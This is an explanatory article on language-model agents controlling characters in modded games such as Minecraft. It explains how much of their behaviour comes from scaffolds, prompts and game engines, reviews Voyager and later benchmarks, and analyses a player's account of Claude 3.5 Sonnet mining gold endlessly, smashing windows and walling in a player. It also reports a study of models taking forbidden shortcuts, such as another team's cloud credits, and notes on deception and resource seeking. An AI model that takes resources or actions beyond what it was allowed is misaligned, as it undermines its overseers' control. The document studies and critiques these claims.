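# What modded open-world games can and cannot reveal about language model agents

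## How a language model comes to act in a modded game

An open-world game is a video game in which the player can roam a large map and pursue objectives in any order or ignore them. Two of the best known are *Minecraft* (2011), where players break blocks of landscape into materials and build with them, and *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim* (2011), a fantasy game of towns, dungeons and scripted characters. A mod is a change that players make to a game, anything from a new sword to a rewritten set of rules. In the past few years, hobbyists and researchers have written mods and companion programs that let a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, control a game character. Their more striking reports describe characters that hoard, lie, cooperate, found religions or burn down buildings.

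A language model on its own only takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program gives the model an observation, the model's output names an action, the program carries out that action, and the result goes into the next observation. Everything around the model that makes this work (prompts, memory, planning steps, code) is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. A character's behavior can therefore come from at least three sources: the model, the scaffold, and the game engine, the software that enforces the game's rules. Much of the difficulty in interpreting reports on these agents is telling the three apart.

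### Why researchers use these games

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the paper on an early Minecraft agent of that name, used Minecraft partly because it imposes no fixed end goal or storyline, unlike most games that AI researchers had studied. Minecraft is also practical for experiments. Mindcraft, free software that connects language models to Minecraft characters, runs on a home computer with one key to a model provider's service. Experimenters can edit almost anything in the game world and restore it afterwards. *Orak* (2025), a set of test tasks across several video games, starts every Minecraft run at the same coordinates and from the same seed, the number from which the game generates its terrain. Commands and results travel as text, so a full log is easy to keep. White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025) collected about 2,000 trials with one model for *Collaborating Action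 by Action*, the paper on Mindcraft.

Skyrim's world is already populated with characters. The page for the Mantella mod, *Bring Skyrim & Fallout 4 NPCs to life with AI*, advertises conversation with more than 2,000 of the games' characters, each with their own background. The player speaks, one program turns the speech into text, a language model writes the reply, and another program voices it. Experimenters who build their own town, such as the simulated village Smallville, do without a ready-made game so that they can write every resident and every rule.

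The same openness makes the results hard to judge. A chess move is bad if it loses the game, but Minecraft has no comparable standard for deciding how many logs a player should have.

### "Get some wood"

A player might type "get some wood" to a Minecraft character controlled by a language model. Mindcraft includes a test version of this request. The goal text is "Collect at least four logs", and the character starts with a wooden axe and has 300 seconds to get four oak logs.

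A language model first needs the game presented as text or images. In Mindcraft, the scaffold supplies the character's status and inventory as text. For most other information, the model has to output a query, such as `!nearbyBlocks`, which returns a list. The agent in *GROW* (2026) instead receives raw frames of 640 by 360 pixels, with no coordinates or internal game data, so the model has to identify things like trees from the image. Text feeds often contain privileged state, meaning information that a player looking at the screen could not have, and supplying it can change what an agent's dispositions appear to be. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a murder game in Minecraft in which two characters had the assigned role (a part, given by the rules or the prompt, that makes some behaviour the way to win) of secret killer. With a full map and everyone's last known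 position, the killers won 40% of games. When limited to a first-person view of whoever was nearby, they killed nobody in ten games. Someone who had run only the second version might have concluded that the models were reluctant to kill, when in fact they could not find anyone.

The model then receives the prompt, which is all the text it is given before it produces anything. A request such as "Get some wood" is a small part of it. The template in White and colleagues' paper has slots for the task, a summary of past events, the character's status, the list of commands and some worked examples of their use. It also includes instructions on how the character should behave: be brief, "don't refuse requests" and, in one version, act "as if you were a typical Minecraft player, rather than an AI". Anyone who reports that such a character agreed to burn down a village should also quote those instructions.

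An experimenter can check how much the rest of the prompt contributes with an ablation, which means removing or swapping one component while holding everything else fixed. White and colleagues ran a small ablation on crafting tasks with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The success rate was 36% with the full prompt, 12% without the memory summaries and 12% without the worked examples. The drop is large, but the set seems to have had only 25 tasks, so it would be a drop from nine successes to three.

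A prompt can also supply the behaviour itself. If the starting memories say that a character distrusts the blacksmith, and the character later accuses the blacksmith of theft, the accusation is seeded behaviour because the experimenters wrote its content.

The model now produces its text, perhaps a friendly sentence followed by `!collectBlocks("oak_log", 4)`. The experimenter has already chosen the model and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to zero for nearly everything, while a sample configuration in Mindcraft's documentation uses 1. At the higher setting, the same character in the same spot may well do something different on the next run, so a single memorable run is weak evidence of how the character usually behaves.

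A set of commands or functions, called the action interface, then turns that line into movement. In Minecraft, it usually relies on Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for controlling bots. According to the documentation for PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, a program can use the library to find any nearby block within milliseconds, dig, build, craft, fight, manage an inventory and chat. Add-ons handle route-finding and block collection. To get some wood, the model may therefore need to write only one line, while ordinary code picks the tree, walks to it and chops it.

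The size of that share depends on the level at which the experimenter sets the interface. White and colleagues describe a lowest level of actions like "jump" and "look up". *GROW* has its agent work at roughly this level, using the equivalents of a keyboard and mouse. The next level up is JavaScript that calls Mineflayer, and the level above that is Mindcraft's set of 47 ready-made tools. To give another player four logs, a model using Mindcraft can issue a single `!givePlayer` command instead of finding the player, walking over, locating the logs in its inventory and dropping four of them. Because the tools handle such steps, a model that fails at the lowest level and succeeds at the highest has not become better at planning.

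The interface also determines which affordances exist, meaning what the game engine or the tool list makes possible, such as stealing, dying or breaking a window. Mantella lists three actions for its characters: follow, attack and forgive. A character limited to those actions can't deliver wood, even if it promises to. The wording of a tool's description matters too. In the command list that Mindcraft gives the model, the entry for `!attackPlayer` includes this sentence: "Remember this is just a game and does not cause real life harm." Mindcraft therefore gives the model an excuse for attacking another player as well as the ability to do so.

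Then the engine applies its rules. In Minecraft's ordinary survival mode, planks, sticks and the first tools all come from wood, so a new player has to gather it to progress. The experimenter chooses the starting conditions. The character in *Orak* begins with nothing, while the cooking tasks of White and colleagues provide livestock, crops, a furnace and a stocked chest nearby. The same model would probably look much greedier for materials in the first world than in the second.

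Some scaffolds also run automatic routines beside the model. For example, *Upload local_demo.json*, a Mindcraft settings file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, switches on modes named self_preservation, self_defense, hunting and item_collecting. These modes are ordinary code that keeps checking the surroundings and responding to them. A character that flees danger or kills a passing sheep may therefore be doing so without any output from the model. Anyone who reported this as the model's will to survive would be reporting an artifact, which is a behaviour, or the appearance of one, that comes from the prompt, the scaffold, the engine or the measuring method rather than from a tendency of the model.

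Last, the outcome is returned as text and added to the next prompt. The wording of this feedback affects what the model does next, as in one transcript from White and colleagues. Two characters had to make a bookshelf. A planning tool listed what one of them still lacked, including one oak log, but it counted only that character's own inventory, and the partner was holding planks and a book. The two then talked about needing six planks, and the first came back with six logs, although one log makes four planks and two would have been enough. The model more likely carried the number six over from planks to logs than chose to hoard, though it looks like hoarding out of context. The tool's list had probably steered it towards gathering when it could have asked its partner.

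### Deception, resource seeking and cooperation

Some things that game agents do are especially relevant to AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend.

Deception is an act or statement that gives another agent a false belief to the deceiver's advantage. Ahn and colleagues treat it as a central safety concern because people now deploy agents that act on their behalf and deal with other agents. Deception also matters because people supervise an AI system partly through what it reports, and a system that misleads them weakens every check that relies on those reports. Not every false statement is deception, however. Mindcraft's prompt warns the model not to write "On my way!" without also issuing the command to walk. A character that makes this mistake tells the player something false, but it isn't deceiving the player because it gains nothing by it.

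Resource seeking means acquiring materials, money, energy or control beyond what the given task needs. It is a concern because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, serve almost any final goal, so a capable agent may pursue them whatever its makers intended. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, point out that many scenarios of large-scale harm become worse if AI agents acquire resources that humans need. Resource seeking is hard to identify in games like Minecraft, where players spend most of their time gathering. What the task needs is clear when an agent is told to collect four logs, but almost undefined when it is told only to play.

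White and colleagues want agents that add to a team's abilities, which requires them to share plans and materials with people and with each other. But agents that work well together could also work together against the people in charge, and safety researchers have begun to test whether models will protect one another from shutdown. Whether a friendly village of agents is good news therefore depends on what they are cooperating on and who can see it.

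### Able to, told to, or unprompted

A model that lies well as the secret killer in a party game has shown that it can lie, and that it will lie when the rules call for it. This does not settle how often it would lie without such rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues distinguish capability, what models can do, from propensity, what they tend to choose. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly lists unprompted scores separately from scores under prompts of graded strength. Obedience falls between capability and propensity, but game reports often present it as propensity.

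There can be a wide gap between what a model is able to do and how often it does it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models simulated office computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the instructions usually forbade, such as taking another team's cloud credits without permission. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those. When the researchers blocked the approved route, so that the job could not succeed without the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. A single demonstration that a model can take the credits would not have shown how often the models took shortcuts, or how much that depended on their other options.

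A model may fail a task even when it has the underlying ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of understanding other people's beliefs because the question confused her, and a model may fail a Minecraft task because it got the command syntax wrong. The paper also warns against reading human-like tendencies into a model's output too readily. Games make this more tempting because the output appears as a named character who walks and talks.

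This bears on construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the property it is named after. A researcher can easily count the items in a chest and label the count "greed", whether or not it measures greed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows that even established tests can have this problem. Switching the same test items between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed the same models' measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

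### Questions to put to each report

Five questions help in sorting what follows. Few reports answer all of them, and a gap is worth noticing in its own right.

- Did anyone ask for the behaviour? In the group tasks of White and colleagues, each character's opening message tells it to start a conversation immediately, collaborate and share resources. Cooperation after that is compliance. It may be skilful or clumsy compliance, which is worth measuring, but it is no sign of a cooperative disposition.

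- Did the experimenters seed it? The seed may sit in a backstory, a starting memory or a worked example, so a reader needs the full starting text to tell. Seeded behaviour can still be informative if it spreads or changes in ways that nobody wrote.

- Did the engine reward or require it? Chopping wood in survival mode and killing crewmates as the assigned killer both fall here. An agent that did neither would simply be playing badly.

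- Would a simple script have done the same? Mineflayer's own example programs include a bot that digs and one that guards an area from monsters, and neither needs a language model. The cleanest check is to run the same scaffold with fixed rules or random choices in the model's place. If the village still ends up with a full storehouse, the storehouse is not evidence about the model.

- Does it survive a change of scaffold or model? Ahn and colleagues object that earlier studies of deception in games used one fixed configuration, which leaves it unclear whether the model or the harness produced the result.

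Tests outside games give some idea of how much that last question can matter. Gringras ran six models on four safety tests, both without a scaffold and inside three different ones, and scored 60,112 answers. On average, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. But one scaffold split each question among several sub-agents and dropped the answer options in the process, which lowered measured safety by 7.3 points overall. On a test of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, that scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better on the same items. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise finds that on some benchmarks changing only the scaffold can alter which models look best, and it recommends testing a model in several scaffolds to judge the model itself. The scaffold probably affects results even more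 in Minecraft, where it may also choose the tree and swing the axe.

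## Single agents in Minecraft: what Voyager did and what its scaffold supplied

Wang and colleagues introduced the Minecraft agent Voyager in May 2023. It is a good case for separating what the model did from what the scaffold supplied, because they published the full prompts and tested the agent with each part removed. They did not train a model for it. Voyager used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 for some secondary tasks. It stored what it learned as text and code outside the models. Its character explored, fought and made better tools without a person choosing its tasks, and in one run it got as far as making a diamond sword.

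### How Voyager picked tasks and learned to do them

Each cycle starts with what Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum, a call to GPT-4 that picks the next task. The prompt lists the character's possessions and surroundings, the tasks it has completed and the ones it has failed. GPT-3.5 adds background by writing questions and answers about the game, such as how to find food in a sparse jungle. GPT-4 then outputs brief reasoning and one short task, such as mining three iron ore. The scaffold leaves health, hunger and the time of day out of the prompt until the character has completed 15 tasks, so that the early tasks focus on basic skills.

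In another call, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. In one of the paper's examples, the first program tries to craft a stone shovel with too little wood. Messages in the game's chat report that the character needs two more sticks and, to make them, two more planks. The scaffold copies these messages into the next prompt, and GPT-4 rewrites the program to get the wood first. The scaffold also copies errors from the code interpreter into the prompt. GPT-4 once tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, and switched to a wooden axe after the error.

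Another instance of GPT-4 then acts as a critic. It uses the task and the character's state after the program has run to judge whether the task is done and, if not, suggests a fix. Because of this step, called self-verification, the researchers didn't have to write a separate success check for every task. The critic also made mistakes, such as not accepting spider string as proof that the character had beaten a spider. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager sets the task aside and requests another.

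When the critic accepts a program, the scaffold stores it in a skill library. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, the scaffold finds the five stored programs whose descriptions match best and pastes them into the prompt. In 309 test lookups, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time. A program for making a furnace can then call the stored program for mining cobblestone in a single line. GPT-4 gets better at the game only because its prompt contains better code, since the model itself doesn't change.

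### Results and ablations

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 prompting iterations each. An iteration is roughly one round of writing and running code. Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. For comparison, they adapted three general-purpose scaffolds to Minecraft. AutoGPT, a program that breaks a goal into subgoals, found 11, 22 and 25 items. ReAct, which has a model alternate between reasoning and acting, never found more than four. Reflexion, which adds written self-criticism to ReAct, found five every time.

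Minecraft's tools progress from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Voyager made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, after an average of 6, 11 and 21 iterations, and a diamond tool in one run, after 102. The paper's headline figure, that Voyager unlocked milestones up to 15.3 times faster, compares those 6 iterations for a wooden tool with AutoGPT's 92. AutoGPT's figure is 92 ± 72 over three runs, so the ratio is very uncertain. It is safer to compare which tools each agent made. AutoGPT made iron tools in every run but never a diamond one, while ReAct and Reflexion never made a wooden tool.

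The researchers also moved the character to a new world, emptied its inventory and set four unfamiliar tasks: obtaining a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 iterations depending on the task. Without its skill library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 and averaged 26 to 36 iterations. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 of 12 when given Voyager's library.

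Wang and colleagues ablated six parts of Voyager's design, trying two different replacements for the curriculum. For three of the variants, they published only a curve and gave no number in the text.

| Change to Voyager | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random tasks in place of the curriculum | 93% fewer items |
| A fixed, hand-written list of ten steps to a diamond | Fewer items (curve only) |
| No self-verification | 73% fewer items |
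| No skill library | Progress levels off late; iron tool after 29 iterations instead of 21; no diamond tool in three runs |
| No chat messages from the game | Fewer items (curve only) |
| No error messages from the interpreter | Fewer items (curve only) |
| GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 for writing code | The GPT-4 version finds 5.7 times as many items |

The random version changed only the choice of task, which was drawn at random from 101 items that Voyager had collected earlier. GPT-4 still wrote the code, with the same functions, library and critic. A 93% drop from 63 leaves four or five items, about what ReAct and Reflexion managed. Changing the model also mattered a great deal, since by the same arithmetic Voyager would have found about eleven items with GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4. The percentages can't be read as shares of the credit, since the two largest drops add up to more than 100%.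 The task order and the model depend on each other. Even a model that writes good code can't do much with a request for a diamond sword at the start of the game, and a sensible order of tasks is of little use if the model can't write the programs. The hand-written list is a weak comparison because it stops at the first diamond, which leaves out most of the items that the score counts.

### A character told to look for rare resources

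Voyager's character wanders constantly, picks up new materials wherever it goes and keeps improving its weapons and armour, so a viewer could easily call its behaviour acquisitive.

The curriculum prompt sets the ultimate goal as "to discover as many diverse things as possible" and to become the best Minecraft player in the world. One rule reads "I should look for rare resources, upgrade my equipment and tools". Another forbids building or digging a shelter, even at night, with the reason "I don't want to stay in one place." The prompt also excludes building, planting and trading, because the scaffold can't easily confirm such tasks from the character's status. The agent was therefore following instructions when it wandered, upgraded its equipment and appeared uninterested in farming or trade.

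The experimenters asked Voyager to find as much as possible, so no amount of gathering would go beyond the goal and count as resource seeking. The item count also doesn't measure wealth, because it includes only distinct kinds of item. A first diamond and a first azure bluet (a small white flower that Voyager picked in its first run) each add one, and a second diamond adds nothing.

An agent could in principle collect more than an individual task requires, but under the critic's instructions, "Exceeding the task requirements is also considered a success". In the first worked example, a character with four logs passes a task that required three. A full chest would also be weak evidence of hoarding, because another example task is to deposit "useless items" in a chest until no more than 20 inventory slots are in use, and a screenshot of the result would look like a hoard.

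The comparison agents make it even harder to infer a motive from the item count. They were told to "explore the world and get as many items as possible", which if anything emphasizes acquisition more than Voyager's instruction did. ReAct ended one run with dirt and a piece of pointed dripstone. If the item count measured a drive to acquire things, Voyager's drive would be far stronger than ReAct's, although both apparently ran on GPT-4.

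### What the character received for free

Voyager never saw the game, because the version of GPT-4 then on sale to developers took only text. Its prompts listed the following, although some of it appeared only after the warm-up:

- the inventory with exact counts, and the equipment worn;
- the names of blocks and creatures within 32 blocks, and of other blocks seen recently;
- known chests, with the contents of those already opened;
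- the biome (the type of landscape), the time of day, health, hunger and the character's coordinates.

Some of this is privileged state. *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024), a paper on a later Minecraft agent, objects that agents like Voyager rely on "omniscient data" such as coordinates and block maps.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a set of functions on top of the Mineflayer library. `mineBlock` finds and collects a given number of blocks, `craftItem` and `smeltItem` turn them into other things, and `exploreUntil` walks in one direction until it finds a target. `killMob` attacks a creature and collects what it drops. The functions for using chests work from any distance. The coding prompt includes a hint that iron ore is usually underground and an instruction to limit block searches to 32 blocks, followed by "Do not cheat." Without that limit, the model could presumably have found ore well beyond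 the character's view.

Death also had few consequences for the character. It came back near the closest ground with its inventory intact, whereas ordinary survival rules make a player drop everything. A reckless or cautious style of play would therefore be weak evidence about self-preservation. The set-up guide from MineDojo, the project's GitHub page, has the user create a world in Creative mode (unlimited materials) on Peaceful difficulty (no hostile monsters) and allow cheats. Those are settings for the host's world, and the character itself may have played under different ones. Voyager's item lists include rotten flesh, which the critic's examples treat as proof that a zombie was killed. A reader would need to know the settings in force at each moment of each run to judge how the character dealt with danger.

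Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, the gateway to another part of the game, but only with help from people, who either looked at the structure and criticised it or broke the job into steps. Later work kept much of Voyager's scaffold. The basic Minecraft agent in *Orak* also receives its observations as text, along with template code and advice about the game. It scores 100 if the target item appears in its inventory and 0 if not.

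### Recalled knowledge and altered rules

GPT-4's training text included a great deal about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues designed the curriculum to draw on that knowledge, and they made their wiki lookup optional because GPT-3.5 already understood the game's mechanics well. A run that looks like discovery may therefore be largely recall. That recall was imperfect, since GPT-4 proposed crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) addresses this kind of error with an agent that stores assumed item dependencies in a graph outside the model and corrects them using only the success or failure of each step.

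Changing the rules of the world shows more directly how much an agent depends on recall. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with Crafter, a much simpler survival game in which the character gathers wood, makes tools and mines diamonds on a flat 64-by-64 grid. It changes the terrain (lava might be safe), the survival conditions (cows might attack) and the task dependencies (mining stone might yield wood, or a table might take diamonds). A search program checked that every achievement was still possible in each new world. The score combines the success rates *s* on the game's 22 achievements as exp(mean of ln(1 + *s*)) − 1, a kind of geometric mean that keeps a few easy achievements from dominating.

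Tang and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4 in several scaffolds, including ReAct and a skill-library agent they simplified from Voyager and a similar system. They also trained DreamerV3, which learns by trial and error and has no language model, for a million steps in each world.

| Score (%) | Ordinary Crafter | Task dependencies changed | Survival and dependencies changed | All three changed |
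|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 8.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 with skill library | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.2 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 4.0 |

The third column of scores is the most informative. DreamerV3, which had no prior beliefs about cows or tables, did slightly better in that world than in ordinary Crafter, so the world doesn't seem to be inherently harder for a system with enough practice. GPT-4 did far worse, probably because much of what it knew was no longer true. When Tang and colleagues wrote the new rules into the prompt, the ReAct agent's score in that world rose from 1.3% to 9.2%. The model could act on strange rules fairly well once it was given them, though it still did better with the ordinary rules written out (11.6%). With all three changes, DreamerV3 also dropped, to 4.0%, so some of GPT-4's failure there must come from the world being harder.

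The agent most like Voyager lost the most when only the dependencies changed. Tang and colleagues point out that its memory kept only successful sequences of steps, which made it hard to work out the new world's rules. They tried a version that, after each subgoal, reflected on what had happened and wrote down possible rules. This version scored 6.9% in that world, where the plain skill library scored 1.5%, but it scored only 0.6% with all three changes. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), a later agent tested on Mars, takes a related approach by checking each proposed action against its learned model of the world's rules.

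Yu and Lu changed recipes in Minecraft itself. Their agent, ADAM, sees its actions labelled only with letters, so it can't infer from a name like `gatherWoodLog` what an action will do. It runs an action several times and records which items disappear and which appear. A language model proposes which items caused the result, and ADAM tests each one by leaving it out and trying again. With altered recipes, ADAM still obtained diamonds, while the agents they compared it with got no further than raw iron within the step limit. However, ADAM can start fresh copies of the game with whatever items it chooses, which ordinary players can't do. Its robustness comes largely from a scaffold that lets it run controlled experiments.

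These altered-rule results come from 2024 models. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced 20 new text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not. Agents play each game five or ten times and can carry experience from one attempt to the next. Using a coding scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average peak of 80.1 on the benchmark's normalised scale and GPT-6 Astra reached 76.2, while the best human result was 84.3. Averaged over all attempts, Opus 5.5 scored 61.0, above the top human result of 53.5. The games are not Minecraft and the scores can't be compared with those from Mars, but they show that current models can learn unfamiliar rules by playing. An agent that steals lunches in its fifth attempt has learned how to win the game, which doesn't by itself show any motive beyond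 winning.

The scaffold still mattered with these stronger models. The earlier Claude Opus 5 had an average peak of 74.5 in the coding scaffold and between 50.7 and 66.1 in six other set-ups. The lowest figure, 50.7, came from a method that stores workflows from successful attempts and discards the failures. It was slightly below the model's 53.4 with no memory between attempts. This looks like the weakness Tang and colleagues found in their skill library two years earlier.

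### Playing from the screen

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that receives video frames and instructions. Its output becomes key presses and mouse movements, and it uses no text state or ready-made functions. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model that also accepts images, and trained it further on recordings of people playing. The model then practised tasks whose outcome a program could check. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments but left out Minecraft, which the team used as a test.

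SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft task categories, including gathering coal, cobblestone and logs, and fighting spiders, zombies and skeletons. The previous SIMA agent had managed two categories, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. Each task had 15 starting conditions, and a category apparently counted even if the agent didn't succeed in all of them, so the result is not a 52% success rate. People with gaming experience who had never played Minecraft succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts at a sample of 16 tasks. The SIMA Team warns against a direct comparison because people tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

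Without this training, the underlying models did poorly in the ten training environments. Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 a code interface, and said explicitly that they were not trying to solve perception or motor control. The two projects therefore measured different abilities, and Voyager's success doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have found a tree on a screen.

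SIMA 2 also complicates the division between model and scaffold. In one experiment, the SIMA Team had one Gemini model propose tasks and another score videos of the attempts, then trained the agent on its own scored play. These roles are similar to those of Voyager's curriculum and critic, but here the results change the model itself. The scoring rubric rewards avoiding unnecessary actions, and the training data include examples of standing still once a task is complete. If a SIMA 2 character collects its logs and stops, its restraint comes at least partly from training, much as Voyager's gathering came from its prompt.

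### Where play stands, and what a demonstration can establish

Published Minecraft scores tend to come from older models than the ones people are using. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) contains 44 tasks drawn from sessions with expert players, and is stricter than Voyager's set-up because it restricts the agent to information from public in-game interfaces. The only model tested, GPT-4o from 2024, failed about a third of the 216 subtasks, often because it didn't ask for a missing detail or hadn't met a precondition. SIMA 2's result is a year old and came from a small model chosen for speed. Both results, like Voyager's one diamond tool in three runs, are better read as a minimum for what agents can do in late 2026 than as a limit.

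The successful run shows that GPT-4 and this scaffold together could make a diamond tool in 2023, even though other runs failed. It gives little evidence about what GPT-4 tends to do when nobody asks it to gather anything.

Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum, the critic, the library, the feedback and the model that wrote the code, but in every version the agent was given items to obtain. Even the random curriculum was a list of such items. They had no reason to remove these tasks, since they wanted to know how far the agent could get. An experiment on resource seeking would have to remove them, or assign one, such as collecting three logs, and then leave the agent in a forest with an axe and no further instructions.

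## Anecdotes and small trials of agents that overdo their instructions

Voyager had instructions to keep collecting, but in October 2024 a few players gave language models much less guidance. They used Mindcraft to connect two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, to a shared Minecraft server, and then asked them for things in chat. One of the players, who posts on X under the pseudonym repligate, called Sonnet "the closest thing I've seen to Bostrom-style catastrophic AI misalignment". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example of such misalignment is a machine that pursues its goal of making paperclips by turning everything it can reach into them.

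### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a shared server

In *AI trying to play Minecraft*, a forum user named Micael reproduced a post by repligate. According to the post, when the players said they needed some gold, Sonnet replied, in effect, that it was now focusing on maximizing gold acquisition. It was very effective, and it wrote self-critical notes in a diary and changed its approach when something didn't work. The players hardly ever saw it, but they kept falling into the holes it had dug.

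Sonnet sometimes brought things back to a chest in the players' house. Each time, it smashed the windows to get in and out, and never used the door or made a hole in a wall.

Later the players asked Sonnet to protect them. It teleported from one player to the next every few seconds, looked for threats and killed any it found. When someone then told it to protect repligate in particular, it wrote a program that did the same things and also put a barrier of blocks around repligate. Repligate at first took this for an attack and ran, but the blocks followed.

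Opus, on the same server, was a "harmless goofball" that often did nothing in the game because it was role-playing in chat.

This is one witness's recollection, and repligate gives no prompt, log, settings or number of sessions. Some of Sonnet's lines seem to be paraphrases ("it would be like"), so not much can be concluded from the word "maximize". Still, the account is specific enough to compare with how Mindcraft works.

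### What Mindcraft does without the model

The model has some control over Mindcraft's modes, the automatic routines that run alongside it. White and colleagues list a `!setMode` command that switches a mode on or off and a `!stay` command that pauses all modes. *mindcraft-ce Persona, Society, And Gameplay Research* (2026), a set of notes on the code of a Mindcraft variant, mentions routines for getting unstuck, self-preservation, picking up items and reacting when underwater. The settings file described earlier also includes self-defence and hunting. These sources are later than October 2024, so the players' version may have differed in detail.

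Mineflayer characters usually move with an add-on that automatically searches for the route with the lowest total penalty. According to PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer-pathfinder* (2020), the route can include breaking and placing blocks. Breaking blocks is on by default, and each broken block adds a small penalty. The `canOpenDoors` setting, which applies to fence gates, is off by default and comes with a warning that it is unreliable. A developer can turn digging off or mark an area where the character must not break anything. Mindcraft can override any of these defaults, but if it didn't, its characters were more likely to dig through a house than to use the door.

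Teleporting is harder to explain. White and colleagues list no teleport command, and ordinary players can't teleport to each other at will. A character with administrator rights can do it by typing a command into the chat, so someone had probably given Sonnet those rights or turned on a cheat setting with the same effect.

The players also gave Sonnet permission to run code it had written, though repligate described it as "terrifying" even before that. Mindcraft turns code execution off by default because the programs run on the host's computer and could be unsafe. With it on, the model can describe a new behaviour through the `!newAction` command and have it turned into JavaScript.

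### Gold, windows and walls

The request for "some gold" gave no amount, and Sonnet apparently treated it as a standing goal. Mindcraft makes this easy because its `!goal` command has the scaffold keep prompting the model to work towards a goal "endlessly", whereas `!collectBlocks` takes a number. If Sonnet used `!goal`, it chose an open-ended command, but much of the persistence that followed came from the scaffold. The scaffold also explains the diary, since it pastes a summary of past events into each prompt. The instructions may also have encouraged Sonnet to persist. The 2025 prompt that White and colleagues published introduces the character as "a task-focused Minecraft bot", though the players may have used a different one.

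Nobody had said how much gold they needed, so there was no clear point at which gathering became resource seeking. The episode would look worse if Sonnet had kept gathering after someone told it they had enough. Mindcraft has a `!stop` command, but repligate doesn't mention anyone trying it.

The holes are there because gold ore is mostly underground, and code that digs straight to it leaves a shaft. A considerate player might fill the shaft in or fence it off. Sonnet could have done so too if it knew the shaft was there, but it may have written only a line like `!collectBlocks("gold_ore", 10)` and received a count of blocks in return.

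The broken windows are the clearest case of behavior that probably came from the route-finder and not from Sonnet. Glass breaks much faster than planks or stone, so a route-finder that counts digging time would prefer a window to a wall, and one that can't open doors would never choose the door. The regularity fits too, because a route-finder tends to produce the same route between the same two points, whereas a model's choices would probably have varied. Even repligate suspected that the windows were "the least-action path". Sonnet could have opened the door with `!activate`, which uses the nearest object of a given type, but only if it knew that its route went through the glass. The broken windows would be no evidence about Sonnet if a fixed script, with no model connected, also broke them while walking to the chest and back. Anyone with the server files could run this test in an afternoon.

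When Sonnet guarded the players, code must have done most of the fighting, because a model takes seconds to write a reply and repligate says the monsters were dead within seconds. Either the self-defence mode or a program Sonnet had written attacked whatever was near. The decision to patrol by teleporting looks like the model's own, although it depended on the players having given Sonnet the ability to teleport.

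The barrier is harder to explain away, because none of the modes mentioned above builds walls around other players, and repligate says that Sonnet wrote the program. Boxing yourself in with blocks is a common way to survive a night in Minecraft, so the model may have taken this tactic from its training text and applied it to someone who hadn't asked for it. The chase is weaker evidence about Sonnet, because a program that looks up the player's position each time it places a block will follow a running player automatically. *mindcraft-ce Persona, Society, And Gameplay Research* describes a scaffold that runs one action at a time, and if Sonnet's program was still running, the model may not have received any text showing that repligate was trying to get away. Sonnet may have made its mistake only once, when it wrote the program, and the code then repeated it.

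repligate also found it eerie that Sonnet thanked the program's output ("Thanks for the stats"), as if it didn't distinguish between living and lifeless parts of its surroundings. But in the transcripts that White and colleagues published, code output arrives in the same running conversation as other characters' remarks. Thanking it is a natural slip in that format.

The contrast with Opus is probably the best evidence in the post about the models themselves. Both played on the same server, apparently through the same scaffold, so the difference must come from the models or from what people asked of them. But it doesn't show that Opus was more careful, because a Mindcraft character acts only when the model outputs a command, apart from what the automatic modes do. A model that writes charming chat and few commands has little chance to break anything. Sonnet may have been better at using the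 tools.

### The Diamond Maximizer

Michael Andrzejewski deliberately tested an agent closer to Bostrom's machine. He built the Diamond Maximizer for a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*. The agent had to turn a fixed region of a Minecraft world into diamond without affecting anything outside it.

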